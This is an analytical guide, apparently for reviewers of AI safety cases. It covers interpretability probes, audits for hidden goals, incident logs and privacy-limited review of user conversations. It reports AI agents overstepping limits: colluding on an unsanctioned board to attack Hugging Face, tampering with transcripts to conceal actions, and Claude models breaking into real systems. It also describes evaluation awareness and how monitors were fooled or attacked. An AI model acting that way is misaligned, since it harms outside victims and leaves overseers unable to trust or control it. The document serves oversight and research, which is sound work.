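When a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its behaviour, such as a suspicion that it is in a test, signs of it may still be present in the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Interpretability is the study of this internal activity, and developers use it to support three kinds of claim in safety cases:

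- a detector recognises when the model is being deceptive
- staff looked for a particular problem, such as unspoken evaluation awareness, and measured how common it is
- a search of the model's internals found no hidden goal.

The claim about hidden goals is the hardest to check, because a search that doesn't work also finds nothing.

### How the tools work

Lie detectors are often probes, small classifiers like those Goyal and colleagues trained. To build one, researchers collect transcripts labelled honest or dishonest, record the model's activations on each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest formula is a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers then set a threshold to determine which scores raise an alarm.

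A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. As Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out, it approximates each list of activations **h** as a sum of recurring patterns:

**h** ≈ **b** + *z*₁**e**₁ + *z*₂**e**₂ + … + *z*ₙ**e**ₙ.

The patterns **e** are called features, and together they form a dictionary that can have more than 100,000 entries. The numbers *z* measure how strongly each feature is present, and training keeps nearly all of these numbers at zero for any one piece of text. A person, or often another AI model, then examines the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label such as "deception".

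*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version of an activation-to-text tool, which starts from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but does not directly reward them for being true. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

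### Four levels of independence

Suppose a developer's dashboard has a bar labelled "deception", which stayed near zero for 10,000 transcripts. A reviewer who sees only the dashboard can confirm that the bar is low. But it could also be low because somebody mislabelled the feature behind it, or because the detector recognises only one kind of lie. To check that a low bar means little deception, the reviewer has to find out whether the bar rises when the model lies. Some ways of doing this rely less on the developer than others.

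| Check | Weights and activations | Data | Computing power | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the developer's code | Saved activations are enough | The developer's test cases and labels | Very little for a probe | Copying errors, omitted results |
| Apply the developer's tool to new cases | The developer runs the model and feeds its activations to the tool | The reviewer's own labelled cases | One run of the model per case, plus the tool | A tool that works only on familiar cases |
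| Rebuild the tool | Raw activations, ideally from several layers; an activation-to-text tool also needs trainable copies of the weights | Training examples as well as test cases | Little for a simple probe, far more for an activation-to-text tool | Mistakes in the code, or a badly chosen layer or threshold |
| Use a different method | Usually the running model, so that the reviewer can alter activations or train it further | The same cases, and sometimes the training data | Varies widely | Faults common to every version of the tool |

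Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 high-end chips for a day and a half, or 576 chip-hours, for the main stage of training a tool for an open model with 27 billion parameters. Rebuilding a tool for a frontier model would take far more compute.

A reviewer who only reruns a study's code can confirm a mistaken result. In *Did you lie?*, a study from AISI, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt a probe that Apollo Research had published in 2025. Apollo had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could match this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, pooled across examples, when it should have used each example's average. After they corrected it, the detection rate on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

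The best example of checking such a claim with a different method comes from Anthropic's own audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The output of the activation-to-text tool suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. Staff suspected faulty training examples and later found some that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in its original language. A reviewer could confirm that these examples exist without trusting the tool.

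### Detectors and unfamiliar lies

Probes often lose accuracy on new kinds of lie, as Goyal and colleagues found with theirs. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors performed near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies for testing them.

Cooney and colleagues tested lies a model tells on instruction separately from lies it learned in training. They made 13 models with secrets. One assumed that the user was female and chose French word endings accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They scored detectors by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. A judge that could read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers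 had kept only lies visible there.

Part of the Apollo probe's problem was its threshold. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but it scored only 0.52 at the chosen threshold. Reviewers should therefore ask for results at the threshold the developer uses, because a probe with a good ranking score can still be useless for detecting lies at that threshold.

Newer probes do much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts, using activations from six layers and many tokens. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report strong results in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' detectors had failed, so a review that dismissed all lie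 detectors because of the June study would already be out of date.

But the probes' training data is largely artificial, and only 5.5% of it contains reasoning. The probes detect statements that the model represents as false, so they could miss an answer that is misleading but true. When lies are rare, even a 3% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than detected lies. If 100 of a million transcripts contained a lie, the probe would catch about 94 of them and raise about 30,000 false alarms.

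### Features and explanations that may not hold up

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a different dictionary of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across different starts. If a developer reports that no deception feature was active, the reason may be that the dictionary didn't contain a deception feature.

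Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small and old model, and found that a typical feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. The features that rarely reappeared mostly responded to spelling or punctuation and had little effect on the model's predictions. A reviewer can therefore train several autoencoders and give more weight to features that recur. The features' labels need a separate check, because Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which automatic labelling produced plausible descriptions even for a model with random weights. Running the same labelling process on such a model would show how often it produces plausible labels when the model has learned nothing.

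Activation-to-text tools often produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, Anthropic's tool produced a description naming a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no way to look up the correct answer for claims about a model's internal reasoning.

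The tool's description of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". To test this causally, the researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activations outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on a smaller model. The description probably captured part of the plan.

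In another test, the model gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one, because its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than a random change did. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface. A reviewer with only query access would probably have failed to replicate the experiment and learned nothing about the explanation.

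### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. The tool flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

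Nobody knows the true rate, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction. It generally fell when they made prompts more realistic, and it rose when they altered the activations to make the model more aware of testing. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to evaluation awareness, but not that its percentages are accurate. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than a check of the written reasoning did, apparently because the randomly sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. If signs of awareness appeared at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 would miss them all about 60% of the time. A reviewer can use such figures to compare two tests or two checkpoints, but should not accept "4% of transcripts" as an estimate of how often the model knew it was being tested.

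### Planting a known behaviour

The best way to measure how often a search misses hidden goals is to plant some. The reviewer fine-tunes several copies of the model to give each a different secret behaviour, then mixes them with unaltered copies. The developer's team searches them all without knowing which have been altered. The miss rate is the share of planted behaviours that the team overlooks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered copies in which it reports a planted behaviour.

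The miss rate determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has a hidden goal, and the search never raises a false alarm. If it misses 20% of hidden goals, a clean result reduces the suspicion to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

If an audit misses 80% of hidden goals, finding nothing lowers the suspicion that a model has one only to about 8%. Estimating the miss rate takes many test cases with planted goals. A team that found all the goals in 13 independent cases could still have a true miss rate of up to 21%, at 95% confidence.

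Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on a model that earlier researchers had secretly trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. An AI agent using the tool could discover this without access to the training data, whereas the successful teams in the 2025 auditing game had that access. Sparse autoencoders did not help reliably. They contained a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd preferences, but none for the underlying goal. The tool's output mentioned the scoring errors when the tool was trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but not when it was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through. A developer who had searched only the later layer could have honestly reported finding no sign of the goal, so reviewers should ask which layers a search covered.

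Planted deception may differ from deception that arises naturally. Cooney and colleagues instructed a model to behave in a certain way, then trained it on the resulting transcripts without the instructions. They warn that this may leave traces similar to those of ordinary instructed lying, whereas natural deception could arise at any stage of training. Researchers can also use only planted lies that they can prove are lies, which excludes the lies that are hardest to detect. Nobody had trained these models to evade the detectors, though a frontier developer might do so by accident.

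Testing a tool on planted behaviours can also make it look worse than it is. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One that was meant to believe its user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. A detector that finds no lie in such a model may be correct. The reviewer should therefore plant behaviours in several ways and report the miss rate for each.

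### Analysing weights that stay with the developer

Working on-site gives reviewers the most freedom to alter activations, follow up strange results and train new tools on the developer's machines. It suits reviewers who need to rebuild a tool or try a different method.

In remote execution, the developer runs the reviewer's code and returns only the agreed results, as in Apollo Research's simplest checkpoint evaluations. This suits a fixed test on the reviewer's own cases and transfers much less data than sending the activations. If each token produces 10,000 activations at two bytes each, one layer's activations for 100 million tokens take up 2 terabytes, while one probe score per token takes up 200 megabytes. Reviewers can practise first, because Anthropic has released its activation-to-text code and trained versions for open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*,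 also released a tool that lists the concepts present at a model's intermediate layers, with a demonstration on an open model.

Secure hardware can help show that the developer ran the code on the right model. Some processors encrypt data while they use it and issue a signed record of the program and files they loaded. This can keep the weights hidden from the reviewer and the reviewer's test cases hidden from the developer. However, the developer usually owns the machine, and someone with physical access to it may be able to defeat these protections. The signed record also cannot show that the company uses the same weights elsewhere.

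All these arrangements depend on the developer keeping the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report never mentions interpretability. Access agreements should require developers to preserve the weights of any model involved in a serious incident, even if current tools could not explain what it did.

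### The state of the field in December 2026

Developers already use probes against misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe that needs little compute screens conversations and passes suspicious ones to a language model. Misuse is easier to probe for than hidden goals, because developers can collect realistic examples of people asking for help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

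Researchers are still far from fully explaining how models work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this.

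The need for interpretability tools is growing. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Anthropic's team does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, a reviewer should accept interpretability results as support for a safety case that also has evidence from behaviour, training records and monitoring, but should object if the case would fail without the interpretability results.

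## Examining incident histories and logs of internal use

A developer can also support a safety case with the model's record in internal use. For example, staff may have used the model for three months and found no concerning incidents. This evidence comes from real work instead of artificial tests, but its strength depends on who checked for incidents, how much of the model's activity they reviewed and what they counted as an incident.

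Anthropic's search of its own records shows how much those details matter. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during exercises that were meant to be simulated. The earliest dated from April. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed, so before the review the company could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incident. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed either.

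In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the review had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic explained in September that the first review covered tests in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the break-ins happened because people were wrong about which tests had an internet connection, so the same mistake could also cause the review to miss them.

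The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, before anyone knew about the incident, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also suspected that some worrying behaviours had gone undetected. That caution was sensible, because the model's record in public use could not reveal a break-in that nobody had noticed during internal testing.

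Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. That review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The wider search is much better evidence than the July review, but mainly about harm done over the internet. A model that damaged code on an internal machine might have left no such signs for the first scan to detect. Finding the four known incidents again is also a weak test of the search. All four came from tests built by the same outside company, so they are probably not independent cases. Even if they were, a search that finds four out of four could still miss up to 53% of incidents, at 95% confidence.

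The number of incidents also depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, adds four kinds of action that the company considers much less severe, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. METR's Frontier Risk Report (2026) rates incidents on two scales instead of applying a single threshold. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection. Reviewers should ask for records of minor incidents too, because a small act of concealment can matter more to a safety case about sabotage than a larger mistake made openly.

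### Questions to ask of an incident log

| | Question | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which activity could have produced an entry? | Total sessions in training, testing and internal use, with the share that staff or software searched |
| Detection | How did the company find each incident? | The source of each entry, such as a monitor, an employee, luck or an outside complaint |
| Time to review | How long did the incident go unread? | The times of the action, the first flag and the first reading by a person |
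| Discarded flags | What did staff or software dismiss? | A random sample of dismissed flags, with full transcripts |
| Closure | What did the company change, and did it work? | The stated cause, the repair, any test of the repair and later corrections |

A carefully worded claim makes its coverage clear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitors found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources in evaluations run inside the company's own sandbox tooling. A reviewer can see from this wording that the claim does not cover tests run elsewhere.

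If most entries in an incident log come from luck or outside complaints, the company's monitoring is probably missing a lot. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A monitor's weaknesses also affect the log. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

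Dismissed flags deserve attention because software may clear most of them before any person sees them. But random sampling could miss many incidents in a search as large as Anthropic's, in which Claude examined 9.2 million transcripts. Even if reviewers drew 300 of those at random and found no incidents, about 92,000 transcripts could still contain one that was overlooked. Reviewers would do better to spend most of their time on transcripts in which the model had the most access or came closest to triggering an alarm.

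Closing an incident investigation too early can leave the cause unfixed. In July, Anthropic thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Staff later reran the models from points within the transcripts and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when the evidence was clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. If it had closed the investigation in July after disconnecting the tests from the internet, it would have missed this problem with the model.

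### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of outsiders examining a developer's incident records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

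On 29 July the three investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only in testing?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

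OpenAI requested the last question. It also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded message boards that agents had used in training since May and agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The review also did not cover how effective the company's safeguards and response were.

The planned two days at OpenAI's offices became six, over three visits, because the first sets of data were incomplete.

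| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the agents' message board activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. It also supplied a copy of the message board, from which the investigators reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files. To test how complete the transcripts were, they took random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, they found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated the share at about 30%.

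After the first visit, the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full set would take much longer to assemble. After the second visit, it agreed to most of a revised request and ran a simple search for every transcript from the test that mentioned the main board. The investigators then sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and six more to a likely author, but could not trace the remaining one.

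Other reviewers should copy this check, because it compares one record with another without relying on whoever selected the transcripts. However, both the search and the sample started from the main message board, so neither could reveal an agent that joined the attack without using the board. The investigators found some communication elsewhere but believed it was a small minority of the total.

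The additional data changed what Wijk and colleagues understood. They had at first thought the name of an important coordinating agent referred to a phase of a project. They did not discover until the third visit that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, though every alteration they found was small. A report based on the planned two days would have missed these alterations.

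The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They had no access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they could read what it did but could not run the kind of experiment that led Anthropic to revise its view of Mythos 5.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One marked redaction concerns how the main model was trained and used, which readers would need to know to judge why it behaved as it did.

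### Using AI to read the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, one person reading 300 tokens a minute full-time would need about 70 years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents searched the whole set for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

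GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too lenient about deception. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and its first search for deception missed the altered transcripts. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

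Anthropic's results suggest that an AI monitor can miss a whole incident if it accepts the reasoning of the model it is checking. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its known break-ins, those that read the chain of thought missed the one by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning had convinced them that the systems were simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to see signs of a real system when researchers showed them the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context.

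A reviewer could give one AI reader only the actions and results from each transcript, give another the reasoning as well, and read the transcripts on which they disagree. Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk that the reader is biased towards copies of itself. If the developer does not want a competitor's model to see its transcripts, the reviewer could run an open-weight model on the developer's machines. The reviewer could also plant a few transcripts with known misbehaviour among the real ones to measure how often the AI readers miss it. People also need to read some transcripts that the AI cleared. Wijk and colleagues mostly read passages that their agents had selected, which could not show them what the agents had overlooked.

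### Whether METR should have accepted the terms

Critics argued that these terms prevented a real investigation. Three people had six days, OpenAI chose the dates and could edit the report, and METR needed the company's goodwill to be invited back. Some thought METR should have publicly withdrawn. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent."

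METR accepted partly for strategic reasons. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They admit that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, but stand by their conclusions.

The admission supports the critics' argument about independence, but METR was probably right to accept. The report contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI. For example, over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined it, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. If METR had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The more serious problem is that nobody independent has examined the questions OpenAI excluded.

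### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a fuller investigation would involve. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents clearly violate human intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers.

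Six of the seven questions OpenAI agreed to resemble ones in the proposal. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. To answer these, METR says investigators would need to

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- see complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
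- interview staff
- use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents.

Ideally, investigators could also run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts quickly. The work at OpenAI fits the description of this first stage, but it is of limited use if a full investigation never follows.

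METR's agreement with Anthropic about the four break-ins is closer to the proposal. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information. Even with more access, reviewers may not find a clear cause. Anthropic searched its own training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found examples, but these did not become more common over training, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

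Air-accident investigators are in a much stronger position than reviewers of AI safety arguments. In the United States, an airline must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, takes custody of them. The agency reads the recorders in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer usually contribute expertise, but the agency leads the investigation and draws the conclusions.

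In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI kept custody of all the evidence. It copied the message board on 20 July, nine days before the investigators arrived, and initially chose which transcripts they would see. It also deactivated and encrypted the main model, which may have been a sensible precaution but left the investigators without the most important piece of evidence. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that the attack was less severe than a plane crash, but they want a federal body with the expertise to investigate such incidents and the power to compel documents and testimony.

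Developers could adopt part of the aviation model without waiting for a law. An access agreement could require them to preserve the model's weights, copy all relevant logs and settings within a day of discovering a serious incident, and give an outside custodian a copy of the logs. From the first day, investigators could then choose transcripts themselves.

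## Examining user conversations within the limits of privacy

Many safety claims concern what a model does for customers rather than for the developer's own staff, and the evidence for these claims is in customers' conversations. A developer may claim that few people misuse the model, that its filters rarely fail when someone does, that the model doesn't harm its users, or that agents follow instructions as well in real work as in tests.

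Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, which found that about 0.002% included requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. If the percentage refers to the whole sample, that is about five conversations. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 per 250,000, even if every conversation was classified correctly. A reviewer would want to read those five conversations, and some of the others to check for violations the analysis missed.

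User conversations are difficult for reviewers to examine because they are the most sensitive evidence a developer holds. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and lawsuits, and about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to be discussed. Although a developer can share its own secrets with a reviewer, it cannot waive privacy on its users' behalf.

### Legal and contractual limits

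The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what a developer can do with personal data, including showing it to a reviewer. Under Article 5, the developer must collect data for specified purposes, use it only in ways compatible with them, and process no more than those purposes require. Article 6 requires a lawful basis, such as consent, a legal obligation, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. Article 9 adds stricter conditions for health, political opinions and other sensitive matters, which often come up in chats. A request for every conversation in March would probably fail these tests, but a request for 500 conversations that a self-harm filter flagged, with names removed, would have a much better chance of passing.

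A review can be easier to justify under privacy law if another law requires it. The European Data Protection Board brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that duties to protect minors under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, can provide a lawful basis for processing personal data if the processing is necessary and proportionate. A developer that volunteers for a review has no such duty, so it would usually have to claim a legitimate interest or ask its users for consent. Truly anonymous information falls outside the GDPR, which is one reason developers prefer to share statistics.

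In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include disclosures made with consent and those necessary to provide the service or protect the company's rights or property. Congress wrote the Act with e-mail and remote storage in mind, and it is debatable how it applies to chatbots. A developer might argue that it is the recipient of messages to its own chatbot and can therefore consent to sharing them, but a cautious developer would get its users' consent first.

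Contracts with business customers can be even stricter. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report.

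### Conversations that nobody kept

A reviewer cannot examine data that the developer never stored. If a developer says it has seen no serious misuse by customers whose data it does not retain, the claim may rest on software that screened each request separately and left nothing for a reviewer to recheck.

Anthropic decided that this was not enough for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it kept prompts and outputs for 30 days from 9 June 2026, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, are visible only across many requests. But many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a compromise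 in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software searches them for patterns of misuse. The system went into public beta in November. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations, and alerts go to the customer without any prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

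Leaving the evidence with customers protects them well, but a reviewer would need permission from each one. The reviewer could instead open a customer account, stage an attack across several sessions and see whether an alert arrives. That would test the detector but not show how often real customers misuse the model. Even ordinary 30-day retention leaves little time. If a review began in August, the business conversations behind a June incident could already have been deleted, unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep them. An agreement to preserve logs after a serious incident should therefore cover customers' conversations too.

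### Letting a model read the conversations

Where conversations do exist, there are several ways to learn from them.

| Method | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a model | Descriptions of groups of similar conversations, with their sizes | Rare events, and any way to check the descriptions |
| The reviewer's questions, run by the developer | A count of each answer | The chance to see why a conversation received its answer |
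| Differential privacy | Counts with random noise added | Accuracy when the count is small |
| De-identified sample | Conversations without identifying details | Context that the redactions remove |
| Secure room | The original text, under supervision | Freedom to copy or publish it |

*Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's early system for summarizing user conversations. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar answers and discards any group that is too small. A larger model describes each remaining group, and another check screens the descriptions for private information.

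The system is now called Anthropic Insights, and outsiders have begun to use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions. Anthropic ran each team's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and returned only group descriptions and counts. The teams studied subjects such as how much time coding agents save and could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

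The same arrangement would need changes before it could support a safety case. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the pilot excluded team, enterprise and API customers (those who connect their own software to Claude), so it cannot support claims about business use. Anthropic also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups for each research team. It shared most of the evidence of misuse but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Withholding them is sensible for public data, but a reviewer checking whether safeguards work needs those descriptions and should be able to see them in confidence.

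The groups also can't show how common a harm is. When a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it finds one, however small. The prompts also encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. In *Clio*'s validation, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description, but the validation tested only descriptions of topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories with an option for "nothing notable".

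Badly worded questions are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude traffic. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the prompt was misphrased. A developer could make such errors easier to find by asking several thousand users for permission to show their conversations to a reviewer. Those users would not be typical, but the reviewer could compare the model's answers with the conversations and estimate its error rate.

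Summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio running on their own machines. They mixed synthetic medical chats with real public ones and planted conversations designed to draw out the private details. Knowing only a user's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, almost always correctly. Using a model to check the summaries for leaks was unreliable.

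Anthropic had hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's results, and they failed to identify anyone in two weeks. But that audit covered only attackers working from published data. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, because the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may have both a motive and advance knowledge of a study. Their experiment doesn't show that the attack would work on Anthropic's live system, but the risk will grow as more people get access. Keeping the questions and sampling dates secret until a study is over is an easy precaution, and Anthropic already withholds the dates.

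### Differential privacy and rare events

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on attacks being impractical. Imagine running the same analysis twice, once with one person's data and once without it. The analysis is differentially private if, for every possible result,

probability with the person's data ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely in one case as in the other, so the result reveals little about any individual.

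The developer protects a count by adding a random number to it. Suppose the developer counts users who asked for help with a weapon, and each user can raise the count by at most one. With ε at 0.5, the standard method adds a number between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time. If the true count is 5 and the random number is −3, the reviewer sees 2. The table shows the range in which 95% of reported counts would fall.

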